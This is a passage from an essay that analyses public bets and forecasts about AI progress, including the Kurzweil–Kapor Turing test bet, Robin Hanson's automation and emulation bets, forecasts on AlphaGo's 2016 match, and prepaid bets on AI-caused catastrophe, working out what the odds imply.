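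A full session consists of at least three such trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A committee of three is supposed to settle such questions. Each side picks one member, and those two choose the third. Any committee member can call a session before 2029 but has to find the money for it, so a machine might be able to pass some time before anyone tests it. The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through an external computer, which may make it difficult to recruit eligible people by 2029.

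The test in Kurzweil's bet is much stricter than the ones that make headlines. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a different Turing test. Kurzweil could have claimed victory, but he found the program lacking and posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed.

*Bet 1* (Kapor, 2002) records stakes of $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Long Bets allows only even odds, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, an essay on Gwern's website. The bet therefore implies that Kurzweil put the probability at 50% or more and Kapor at 50% or less, which their choice of sides already suggests. Even for that, the bet is not strong evidence, because all stakes on the site count as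 charitable donations, tax-deductible when the bet is made, as Wired reported in May 2002. The loser has already given the money away and loses only the choice of charity and some pride.

The two men's reasons are more informative than their odds. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that a judge could ask about anything in human experience, and that a computer with no body, senses or feelings could not answer convincingly. He granted that a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT or win *Jeopardy*, since he thought these depended on recalling facts. But he believed most human knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and never write it down. He concluded that a machine that had read a whole library would still be a kind of "idiot savant" that a judge would easily spot.

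According to Kapor, Kurzweil planned to scan the brain in great detail, work out the algorithms in each region, build a computer based on them, and have it read scanned books. Kapor doubted that anyone knew enough about the brain to say this would work.

Language models have weakened Kapor's argument about books. They learned mostly from text, yet they can discuss grief or the smell of coffee well enough that their lack of a body rarely shows. But nobody built them by scanning a brain, so Kurzweil may win the bet through a method he didn't describe.

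Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win. By September 2025, the 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) together gave him an 85% chance. In July 2025, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave him 60% in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* That market resolves in his favour only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won. Part of the gap may reflect doubt that anyone will organise 24 hours of interviews properly and on time. Both figures predate the models of 2026, so they probably understate his chances today.

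### Emulations or something else

Hanson bet Joshua Fox, a LessWrong member, on how AI would arrive. In the 2008 debate Hanson had expected machine intelligence to come from ems, or emulated human brains. The bet settles when human-level or better artificial minds first routinely control more computing power than ordinary humans do. Hanson and Fox measured computing power in gate operations per second and gave human brains an equivalent score. Hanson wins if emulations control more of the machines' share at that moment, and Fox wins if other AI does. The loser owes the winner whatever $3,000, invested in funds like the S&P 500 on the day of the bet, has become.

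The bet doesn't show when either man expected human-level AI. It has no deadline, and LessWrong's list of its members' bets, which is arranged by the year they fall due, puts it under "decided eventually". Because the stake grows with the stock market, neither side gains by waiting. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2030 could have taken the same side as someone who expected it in 2300.

The even odds do bound a conditional belief. Let *q* be the probability Hanson gave to emulations dominating, assuming that some kind of artificial mind does. Call the value of the invested stake *E* in a future dominated by emulations and *A* in one dominated by other AI. The bet is worth taking for Hanson if *qE* ≥ (1 − *q*)*A*, or

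*q* ≥ *A*/(*A* + *E*).

If the stock market does equally well in both futures, this gives the usual 50%. If Hanson expected emulations to make shares twice as valuable as other AI would, he could have taken the bet with a *q* of only a third. Linking the stake to the index protects it against decades of inflation but makes the odds harder to interpret.

The two men agreed that the bet is void if its terms make little sense by then, for instance if nobody can say what counts as general intelligence or which devices control which. They later added a clarification, which Hanson posted with the terms. A judge should imagine a spectrum from a copy of the cell connections in one particular brain to the general algorithms that "typically appear in AI journals today", and ask which end the winning technology is nearer to.

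On that test Fox is far ahead, since language models came from work published in AI journals and nobody has emulated a human brain. The trigger could still be some way off, because every living person's brain counts on the human side. AI could be doing much of the world's work before it controls more computing power than people do.

Hanson's reasoning has held up better than his side of the bet. He argued that a mind, like a city or a legal code, contains a huge amount of detail adapted to its surroundings, and that inheriting this detail is much easier than reinventing it. He concluded that successful artificial minds would copy human ones. Language models do inherit a great deal of human detail, but they take it from what people have written. Hanson seems to have been right that inheritance would matter but wrong about its source, and the bet's outcome depends only on the source.

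### The offers of late 2014

By late 2014 many people were again predicting that computers would soon take a lot of jobs, and Elon Musk had just warned of serious danger from AI within ten years at most. Hanson pointed out that people had issued warnings about automation every few decades for centuries. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) reasoned that if software were about to replace many workers, firms would want far more of it and more hardware to run it on, so purchases of computer hardware should soar. He offered to bet that several official statistics would not change nearly that much by 2025.

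| Statistic for the United States | Starting point | Hanson bet it would not | Odds he gave | Implied probability, at most | Taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics hardware as a share of the economy | 1.56% in 2012 | rise above 5% | 20 to 1 | 1/21 = 4.8% | @harryh on Twitter, for $50 |
| Labour's share of income | 58% | fall below 40% | 12 to 1 | 1/13 = 7.7% | Chris Hallquist, $100 against $1,200 |
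| Computer science and engineering as a share of college majors | 7.9% in 2010 | rise above 15% | 8 to 1 | 1/9 = 11.1% | None listed |
| Number of computer science majors | 43,000 in 2010 | rise above 200,000 | 10 to 1 | 1/11 = 9.1% | None listed |

Another Twitter user, Sam (@sflicht), undercut Hanson on hardware by offering 30 to 1, which implies a probability of at most 1/31, or 3.2%.

These thresholds were a long way off. The hardware share had been falling since 1997, when it was 2.3%, and would have had to more than triple. Labour's share had dropped six points in a decade, which Hanson thought was a clear break with the past, and would have had to drop another 18. He didn't blame automation for most of that drop and thought the decline might well continue for other reasons. His 7.7% therefore covers a fall in labour's share from any cause, and his probability for automation alone was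 presumably lower.

On 1 January 2025 Hanson added a note to the post: "I've won the bet, but Chris Hallquist is nowhere to be found." Since he named Hallquist, he meant the bet on labour's share.

He won comfortably on hardware too. Computer and electronics manufacturers in the United States produced $299.8 billion of value added in 2024, according to the industry series in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025). The bureau's *Gross domestic product excluding final sales of computers* (2025) was $29,152.5 billion that year. That total omits a small part of the economy, but it is close enough to put the industry's share at about 1.0%. The industry would have had to be almost five times as large to reach 5%.

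If "by 2025" includes the year 2025, Hanson still won. *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024), a detailed table from the same bureau, puts hardware at 1.1% of the economy in 2023 and all durable-goods manufacturing, which includes cars, aircraft, furniture and steel, at 5.5%. For him to lose, computer makers would have had to grow in two years to nearly the size of that whole sector. Final sales of computers added only 0.01 percentage points to economic growth in 2025, according to the bureau's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026).

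Winning at such long odds doesn't prove much. If one person had given the hardware boom a 5% chance and another 30%, the first would have given Hanson a 95% chance of winning and the second 70%. His win therefore favours the first person's estimate by a factor of only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. The other offers don't count as separate successes, because all four rested on the same belief that no automation boom was coming.

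### What the hardware share leaves out

Adjusted for price changes, the value added by American makers of computers and electronics fell by about 4% between 2021 and 2024, according to the bureau's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025). Demand for AI chips rose sharply in the same period. Hanson had argued that an automation boom would lead Americans to buy more hardware, but he bet on a measure of how much they produced.

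An industry's value added is the wages, profits and production taxes (less subsidies) it generates inside the country. If an American cloud company buys $1 million of servers made in Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports. American manufacturers earn nothing from the purchase, so it doesn't raise the hardware share. The domestic part of a data centre doesn't raise it either, because the building counts under construction and the electricity under utilities.

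Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that the capital investments of five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) totaled about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and should top $800 billion in 2026. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI training campus. Much of it is imported, which has kept the boom surprisingly small in the national accounts. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that imports of computers and chips subtract about as much from measured growth as investment in computers and software adds. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the buildout by itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. He explains that the effect is small because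 most of the investment is imported, and cautions that one model's estimate is not definitive.

Hanson probably would not have lost by 2025 even on a better measure. The five companies' spending that year came to about 1.4% of GDP. Adding all of it to the domestic hardware share, as if none of it went on buildings or was already counted in that share, gives about 2.4%. This is very rough, since a proper measure of purchases would also include everyone else's imported phones and laptops, and would have started from a higher level in 2012. The same calculation with the spending projected for 2026 gives about 3.8%, so the result would have been much closer with a slightly later deadline.

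Hanson wrote that it would be better to bet directly on software demand, and on figures for the whole world, but that these seemed hard to find. World figures would have solved the import problem, because the world as a whole has no imports. Software demand is harder to judge, but American figures for two broader categories don't look like a boom. The information sector, which includes software publishers but also film and broadcasting, made up 5.5% of the economy in late 2024 and 5.6% a year later, according to the bureau's *Value Added by Industry* (2026). A broader group that combines most computer manufacturing with software, telecommunications and data processing went from 6.6% in 2016 to 7.0% in 2023.

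Hanson was therefore right that AI would not transform the American economy by 2025, and the software figures support him better than the hardware figures do. He was less right that a surge in demand for hardware was far off, since one was well under way when his deadline passed. If the chips were imported, the hardware share would not have shown a boom of that size, or even one twice as large.

### When the other side disappears

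Hallquist's disappearance cost Hanson $100, which he can presumably bear. It matters more for how to read bets of this kind, because the usual formula assumes that the loser will pay. Suppose Hanson had thought there was only a probability *c* that he could collect. Staking *a* to win *b*, he would break even or better when

*p* ≤ *cb*/(*a* + *cb*).

Hanson staked $1,200 against Hallquist's $100. If Hanson had only a 50% chance of collecting, the highest probability at which the bet was worth taking falls from 7.7% to 4.0%. Hallquist needed to put the probability at 14.3% or more if he thought there was a 50% chance that Hanson would pay. Someone who suspects that he won't be around to pay risks very little, so his acceptance is poor evidence of what he believes.

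A reader had made a similar point about the bet with Fox, saying that it depended completely on mutual good faith and that people in opposing ideological camps wouldn't trust each other that much. If so, surviving bets will tend to be between people who already get on, and the widest disagreements will be missing.

Long Bets deals with this by collecting the money at the start, but it allows only even odds, which loses most of the information a bet could provide. More recent bettors have tried to get both secure payment and informative odds. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that American GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists every party's full name, website and stake. The 4 to 1 odds imply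 that MacAskill's side put the probability at 20% or more and Moll's side put it at 20% or less. The two sides disagree about growth itself, so they don't need a stand-in like the hardware share.

### Common sense by July 2026

Hanson gave his longest odds in a review of *The Economic Singularity*, in which Calum Chace argued that machines might leave most people unable to earn a living within a few decades. Chace reported that Geoffrey Hinton had said in May 2015 that he expected machines to demonstrate common sense within a decade. Hanson offered 50 to 1 against "full human level common sense AI" in that time, staking $5,000 against Chace's $100. The offer implies that Hanson put the probability at 1/51 or less, just under 2%.

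Chace took the bet in the comments on Overcoming Bias, adding that Hanson was betting against Hinton's judgment rather than Chace's. Hanson replied that they would judge the bet after 23 July 2026, which puts the agreement in July 2016. He thought the answer would be clear enough for them to rely on each other's honour. Chace still suggested an impartial judge they both knew, and they settled on David Wood.

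Wood does not seem to have published a ruling, and the answer is not as clear as Hanson expected. Neither man had defined "full human level common sense". The nearest thing to a direct test is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

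The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times in a row. The top five averaged 85.8% on this much harder measure. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and only four of the 136 families specifically test common sense and physical reasoning.

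The human results don't support the conclusion that people have common sense and models still lack it. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three out of four people could answer. The researchers had also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, which put the models at a disadvantage. Nobody tested people for consistency. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, they would get all 16 answers in a family right only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes surely cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but there is no reason to assume it would be near 100%.

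Most of the high scores came from models released too late to help Chace. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions in late July 2026. The other two were lightweight Gemini models that Google launched on 21 July, two days before the bet's deadline. In May and June, the researchers wrote more than 300 simple questions that at least one of five then-current models got wrong, though one of the five was small and cheap, and a single mistake in four tries was enough to count.

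Two other tests from the autumn of 2026 found similar gaps. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 questions about visual tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at intuitive questions about images. Misperceiving the picture explained 53% of the failures and faulty abstract reasoning only 5%. The remaining failures, about 41%, came from not inferring something the picture implied but didn't show. These are the most relevant to the bet because that kind of inference is close to what most people mean by common sense.

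Hanson probably deserves to win, because he wrote "full" and the models available in July 2026 still made mistakes about everyday scenes that few people would make. The win would be narrow for someone who gave odds of 50 to 1. In 2016, anyone who thought Chace had even a 10% chance of winning should have expected to make about $410 by taking his side.

One of Hanson's readers objected at the time that "full human level" was a much higher bar than Hinton had set, and that rudimentary common sense might be enough to make "profound dents" in the economy. Hinton had predicted only that machines would demonstrate common sense by May 2025. By then chatbots were answering everyday questions for hundreds of millions of people, so on most readings his forecast came true.

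## Forecasts, bets and comments on the 2016 Go match

A Go match has a clear result, which makes it much easier to judge than a bet about common sense. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. People had left comments, bets and numerical forecasts about the match, so a reader can check each kind of record against the same result.

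### Ten years away

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. They have far more possible moves each turn than chess players, and counting pieces doesn't show who is ahead, so the methods that had beaten the world chess champion didn't work for Go. The best programs before AlphaGo randomly sampled promising lines of play. AlphaGo added neural networks that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained them on strong players' games and then on games the program played against itself.

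In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one amateur grade, or dan, a year. He wrote that they might beat the world champion in about a decade if that rate continued. Rémi Coulom, a leading Go programmer, guessed "maybe ten years" at about the same time, though he said he didn't like making predictions.

After the match, Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) said the win came "a decade earlier than many predicted". Google had good reason to say this, but the old records mostly support it. Bostrom's and Coulom's guesses point to about 2024, so AlphaGo won about eight years early.

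### Any professional would do

The Metaculus question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015), posted on 22 December 2015, was about Go. A win against any ranked professional would count, not only one against the champion. The page now shows that 131 forecasters gave this a 90% chance and that it happened, but this alone doesn't show that they foresaw AlphaGo.

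The users' combined forecast was 90% when the question closed on 1 March 2016. On 27 January, DeepMind had announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, five games to none in a private match in October 2015. DeepMind had also arranged a five-game match against Lee, a professional of the highest rank, 9-dan, to begin on 9 March. So the forecasters knew that a program had already beaten one professional and would soon play another. Even if AlphaGo lost to Lee, it had the rest of the year to beat a weaker player.

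The forecast from before the announcement is much more informative. A reader who later discussed the question's history put it at about 20%. The Fan Hui match didn't count because it took place in 2015, but these forecasters doubted that a program would do within a year what one had already done two months earlier. They were clearly surprised, though a person can reasonably doubt that a breakthrough will come in a particular year and still believe it is close.

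### Lee Sedol's chances

The Fan Hui result changed opinions quickly, but people still disagreed. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, reprinted from Nature, collected predictions on the day of the announcement. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, would have bet on the human, though he thought a machine might catch up within a year or two. An expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) thought it "quite likely" that superhuman play was within reach.

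Top Go professionals were more confident. Lynn reported in a University of British Columbia memo, written when Lee was two games down, that they and Lee had expected an overwhelming human victory.

The largest set of dated forecasts comes from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. Its question *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters. AlphaGo became the favourite on 9 February, a week after the question opened. On 8 March, the day before play began, the crowd gave AlphaGo a 65% chance. Metaculus users gave it 64% on a separate question. Good Judgment Open lists a final crowd forecast of 98%, but its question closed on 12 March, when Lee had already lost at least two games.

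Some superforecasters on Good Judgment Open disagreed strongly with the crowd. One, who posted as Jean-Pierre, gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning, then 5%, and ranked this among his five most confident forecasts out of about 50. He argued that Fan would be very lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had beaten AlphaGo twice. He added that chess programs had needed nine years to get from beating an International Master to beating the world champion, while DeepMind had five months. He also relied on a professional commentator, Myungwan Kim, who thought AlphaGo would stop improving if it mostly played itself. That was a bad guess, since AlphaGo Zero later surpassed AlphaGo by playing only itself.

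The best argument in the thread came from a user called WJK, who asked why, if AlphaGo really had a 5% chance, DeepMind had scheduled the match for March instead of giving itself more time, and why it had offered a million-dollar prize. DeepMind knew how strong its program was. Jean-Pierre answered that he didn't want to read too much into the company's actions.

On Good Judgment Open, WJK also questioned a superforecaster who gave AlphaGo an 8% chance. WJK asked whether he would stake $3 to win $2 on Lee, a bet worth taking if AlphaGo's chance was below 40%. The superforecaster called such odds a "no-brainer" and said he would be willing to bet, "but I won't". He added that forecasting on the site was technically a game, and that part of his 8% was "playing the game".

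That admission is a reason to doubt that forecasts on such sites are sincere. Even under a proper scoring rule, someone who wants to top a leaderboard may do better by exaggerating their disagreement with the crowd, because agreeing with everyone else can't move them ahead. His forecast might still have been close to what he believed, but it is weaker evidence of his belief than a bet at known odds would have been.

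The table gives the Brier score each forecast would earn on this one question, where zero is perfect.

| Forecaster | Date in 2016 | Chance given to AlphaGo | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open crowd | 8 March | 65% | 0.12 |
| Metaculus users | Just before the match | 64% | 0.13 |
| Hajin Lee | 27 January | 50% | 0.25 |
| Superforecaster who declined to bet | February | 8% | 0.85 |
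| Jean-Pierre | February | 5% | 0.90 |

Jean-Pierre's reasons were sensible, and one miss is weak evidence against either superforecaster. But WJK's argument was available to him before the match, and it was a good reason to give a probability well above 5%.

Once AlphaGo started winning, some people overcorrected. Irpan (2016) posted his thoughts after each game and later published them almost unedited, because editing would "add in my unconscious bias from knowing the match outcome". After the first game, he was already reading comments from people who regretted not betting on 5–0, and he objected that nobody could infer that score from one game. After the second, 73 forecasters answered Metaculus' question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining*. They gave Lee a 25% chance, and he won the fourth game.

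A commenter in the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* had calculated Lee's chances from his first two defeats alone. If every value of his chance *p* of winning a game was equally plausible before the match, the probability density after two losses is 3(1 − *p*)². His chance of winning all three remaining games, and so the match, is then 5%. The same assumption gives him a 50% chance of winning at least one of them, twice what Metaculus users gave him. The Metaculus users had also seen how he lost, which may have justified some of the difference.

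By 2017 hardly anyone expected a human to beat AlphaGo. In the Go forum poll *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*, pookpooi asked whether AlphaGo would beat both Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and a team of Chinese professionals. Of 53 voters, 46 expected it to win both. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had given a 90% chance that no human would beat AlphaGo that year. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) wrote that this seemed "like a freebie in retrospect" but perhaps hadn't been obvious after Lee's win in the fourth game. Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017* (2017) now displays a more confident forecast, a 1% chance of a human win, but the question stayed open until 31 December 2017, when the outcome was almost certain.

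### Yudkowsky's lost bet

On the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that people sometimes asked him for signs that little time might remain before advanced AI. He considered this win such a sign, unlike Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov, and wrote that it came at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. In the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo*, one reader replied that his argument "proves too much", since people could have said the same when programs mastered draughts or chess.

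Yudkowsky made his longest public comment during the match (Yudkowsky 2016, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*). He wrote most of it after the second game, posted it during the third and added a note after AlphaGo lost the fourth. He argued that AlphaGo fitted his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson because one company had an important insight and jumped far ahead, without buying parts from the companies that already sold Go programs or trading parts with them. He granted that DeepMind had reused a well-known search method and had trained the October version on a large database of human games. He also described progress as abrupt, saying that AI was about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January".

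On 17 January 2017, Yudkowsky commented on a post by the economist Bryan Caplan, who had just bet against him on whether AI would end the world. He wrote that he had made two "multi-thousand-dollar bets" in 2016 and lost both, one against Donald Trump winning the presidency and the other against AlphaGo beating Lee. He said that both times he had sided with the superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's research programme.

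The March essay doesn't mention the bet. Someone who read only the essay would think that Yudkowsky's theory had just passed a test and would probably assume that he had expected AlphaGo to win. The 2017 comment alone suggests that he underestimated AI, which is hard to reconcile with how alarmed he was in January. He seems to have thought that the Fan Hui result was a huge advance but that Lee would still win. Schaeffer took much the same view.

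He later believed that AI had caught up with the best players by about late January, yet he couldn't have bet on Lee before 27 January, when DeepMind announced the match. He reached that judgment after seeing AlphaGo win, so it isn't evidence of what he believed in February.

Because Yudkowsky didn't give the odds, we can infer less from his bet than its size suggests. Even money would imply that he put AlphaGo's chances at 50% or less, while staking $4 to win $1 would imply 20% or less. He also tweeted early in the first game that a 3–2 result, whoever won, would surprise him most. That is consistent with expecting one player to win easily, probably Lee.

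### The 2021 argument

In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve fairly smoothly. In their chat log, published with Cotra, Yudkowsky treated AlphaGo as evidence that people who think like Christiano are taken by surprise. He recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee. He hadn't disagreed, and "bet with them and then updated afterwards". As the match approached, he had become nervous and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet on it.

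A reader checked this and found the two crowd forecasts of about 65%. Another reader pointed out that if the forecasters had been right and Yudkowsky wrong, the lesson would be to trust forecasters more and Yudkowsky less. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters, not everyone on the sites. He said he might have read Jean-Pierre's comment at the time, but warned that this memory could be false.

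In his 2017 comment, written ten months after the match, he already said that he had bet alongside the superforecasters, so he didn't invent this in 2021. But the comment doesn't include the 20% figure, and two superforecasters' forecasts of 5% and 8% don't establish what superforecasters as a group believed. The larger crowd was surprised in January, not in March.

Christiano's defence was that AlphaGo wasn't very far above the earlier trend. He measured strength in stones, after the handicap system in which a weaker player puts extra stones on the board before play begins. His estimate went roughly as follows:

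- Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and by 2012 they had reached the fourth or fifth amateur dan.
- The AlphaGo that beat Fan was four or five stones stronger than the 2012 programs. Extra computing power during play explained about one of those stones.
- The best humans were only one or two stones stronger than that.
- AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, gained about eight more stones. This put DeepMind seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, about three of them due to computing power.

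He called this perhaps six years ahead of schedule, then settled on about five years ahead of the nearest competition.

Yudkowsky distrusted the unit because he thought the obvious measure was Elo, a rating system based on how often players beat each other. He worried that someone had searched in hindsight for a measure that made the past seem predictable. Going from strong amateur to top professional in four years seemed enormous to him, and he also doubted that the 2012 programs had been as strong as people claimed.

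Christiano replied that he was already using Elo, since by a "stone" he meant a fixed Elo difference, which DeepMind put at 230 points. But he redid the calculation and got a much larger answer. He put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year and AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. With five years having passed, its lead over the trend was

3,200/200 − 5 = 11 years.

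He subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play, and a little more because games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in strength, which left seven to nine years. He later edited the message to say that his best guess for the jump was probably ten years, roughly double his estimate before Yudkowsky's challenge. He agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

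The underlying data are too poor for much precision. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* warns that the early figures are unreliable because programs seldom played in human tournaments. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots programs that ran on very different machines. Programs at a November 2014 event ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan.

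The ten-year figure also describes AlphaGo Zero, although the argument had started with the 2016 match. Christiano first estimated that the best humans were five to seven stones stronger than the programs of 2012. If programs had gained a stone a year, they would have caught up between 2017 and 2019, so AlphaGo beat Lee only one to three years early. Christiano later said he had understated this part of the jump, but he didn't give a new figure. Yudkowsky remembered the first AlphaGo as a bigger shock than AlphaGo Zero, which is the reverse of what Christiano's numbers would suggest.

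Bostrom used a similar trend in 2014 and arrived at about 2024. Christiano noted that the graph he had posted dated from 2014, so the trend itself is not a product of hindsight. Their estimates differ on how far the programs still had to go. Christiano based his partly on measurements that DeepMind published with the Fan Hui result, which Bostrom didn't have. Bostrom's figure is therefore better evidence of what someone extrapolating the trend at the time would have expected, and that person should have been surprised in 2016.

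A more careful believer in gradual progress might have adjusted the trend for Google's money. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which the Future of Life Institute republished the day before the match, Brundage wrote that the Fan Hui win was perhaps a few years early. He argued that people should have expected faster progress once a large company made a serious effort, because earlier programs had come from small teams with little data or hardware. MIRI had taken the opposite view in *MIRI's February 2016 Newsletter* (2016), calling the win "a major break from trend". Both interpretations were published before Lee played a game, but after the Fan Hui result, which was the real surprise.

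Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether he was on the record "back then" as expecting AlphaGo to win because it was on trend. Christiano said he would search his old LessWrong comments, and the conversation moved on. Without such a comment, the records can't show whether the result surprised Christiano. Yudkowsky lost money on the match, and he conceded in the discussion that he couldn't have said in 2015 that Go would break above its trend.

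Yudkowsky's theory was that some trends would break upward without anyone knowing which. AlphaGo is an example, but choosing it afterwards leaves out the trends that didn't break. Christiano said that translation, self-driving cars and image recognition had all been long slogs, and that big jumps happened mostly where few people had been working. A fair test would need a list of trends drawn up in advance, with each man's estimate of how many would break. Yudkowsky suggested betting on such a portfolio and Christiano was willing, but they couldn't agree that day on what to include.

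## Bets on whether AI would end the world, 2008 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano could not agree on which trends to bet on, though the loser of such a bet could have paid. But someone who bets that AI will kill everyone wins only when nobody is left to pay and there is nothing left to buy. They can only lose money, so no odds would make the bet worth taking.

Bettors get round this with prepaid bets. The person who doubts the disaster pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist repays the money with a premium if the disaster hasn't happened by an agreed date. A pessimist who turns out to be right could spend the money before the disaster.

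Yudkowsky sketched an arrangement of this kind in August 2007. Suppose one person expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and another expects it in 2030. The second pays the first an ounce a year until 2020, and then gets two ounces a year back. Yudkowsky hoped a market in such contracts would show when people expected an apocalypse. Hanson objected that it would mostly show interest rates, because people prefer money sooner for many reasons that are hard to separate from a belief in doom. Yudkowsky accepted this and added a note to his post, but he still went on to make several such bets.

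### Ten dollars against a thousand

The earliest bet came out of Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. Under Yudkowsky's 2008 post *disjunctions antipredictions etc*, a commenter called Unknown predicted that somebody would design a superintelligent AI without considering "Friendliness" at all, Yudkowsky's word for giving an AI goals that are good for humans. Unknown wrote that the world would not end and that it would be "interesting to hear Eliezer's excuses". Yudkowsky asked whether Unknown expected money to be worth anything if that happened. If so, Yudkowsky would take $10 immediately and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the prediction came true.

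Unknown mailed the $10 and enclosed a means of identification so that no impostor could claim the winnings. Unknown also admitted to moving "a very small amount" towards Yudkowsky's view after seeing that he was willing to bet.

At 100 to 1, Yudkowsky seems to have been 99% sure that a carelessly built superintelligence would end the world. But he pays only if two things both happen. Call them *S*, that somebody builds superintelligence without attention to Friendliness, and *W*, that the world survives it. Leaving interest aside, he gains if

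P(*S* and *W*) = P(*S*) × P(*W* given *S*) ≤ 10/1,000 = 1%.

A person who is certain of *S* needs to be 99% sure of doom to take Yudkowsky's side. Someone who gives *S* a 10% chance needs to be only 90% sure that *S* would lead to doom, and someone who gives it a 1% chance can take the bet even if they are certain the world would survive. Yudkowsky didn't think superintelligence was that unlikely, but his institute hoped to build a Friendly one first. The more faith he had in that plan, the less we can infer from the bet about what he expected from a careless builder.

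The bet also has no deadline, so interest loosens the bound. If superintelligence arrives after *t* years and Yudkowsky can earn a real return of *r*, the 1% becomes (1 + *r*)ᵗ%. After 30 years, it would be 1.8% with a 2% return and 4.3% with a 5% return.

In the same thread, Hanson evidently put the chance of "an actual single AI fooming suddenly" and then killing or enslaving everyone at "less than 1%". This estimate did not cover every way AI might go badly, and he added that even a 1% risk was serious.

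Readers saw at once that Unknown's bet would be hard to settle. One asked how long the world had to last and what would count as an AI. Unknown thought a week was enough, since Yudkowsky seemed to believe an AI could take over in that time. Unknown also thought the AI only had to be clearly more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky didn't reply, and Unknown later took his silence as agreement. Another reader wondered how Unknown could prove that the designers had ignored Friendliness.

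This last question now matters most, because the leading AI developers all do some work on safety. Unknown later argued that just trying to contain an AI would not count as attention to Friendliness. By January 2017 the same person, then posting as entirelyuseless, was describing the bet as being about whether "someone creates nonaligned superintelligent AI" and the world survives. If a developer tries hard to align a superintelligence and fails, but everyone lives, Unknown wins under the 2017 description but probably not under the 2008 one. The register of members' bets on LessWrong preserves the original wording, so a judge could see the difference.

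According to the 2017 comment, it was also certain that any future AI would be nonaligned and that the world would survive. The only real doubt was whether anyone would build a superintelligence at all. So although the two men were arguing about *W*, Unknown's chance of collecting depended almost entirely on *S*.

Yudkowsky made another prepaid bet in 2012, with a LessWrong member called MixedNuts. He received $100 and owes $200 in real terms in 2112 if the Earth still exists in its current form, with disease, old age, work and natural birth. He would therefore win if a benevolent AI cured ageing, as well as if an AI killed everyone. It was also barely a bet, because he could expect to profit even if he was sure of losing. As Yudkowsky pointed out when he accepted, doubling your money in a century is a return of 0.7% a year. At 2% a year, his $100 would grow to about $720 by 2112. MixedNuts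 knew this and joked about refusing to listen to it.

### One hundred dollars against two hundred

The best-known bet of this kind dates from January 2017. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay him back $200, adjusted for consumer price inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

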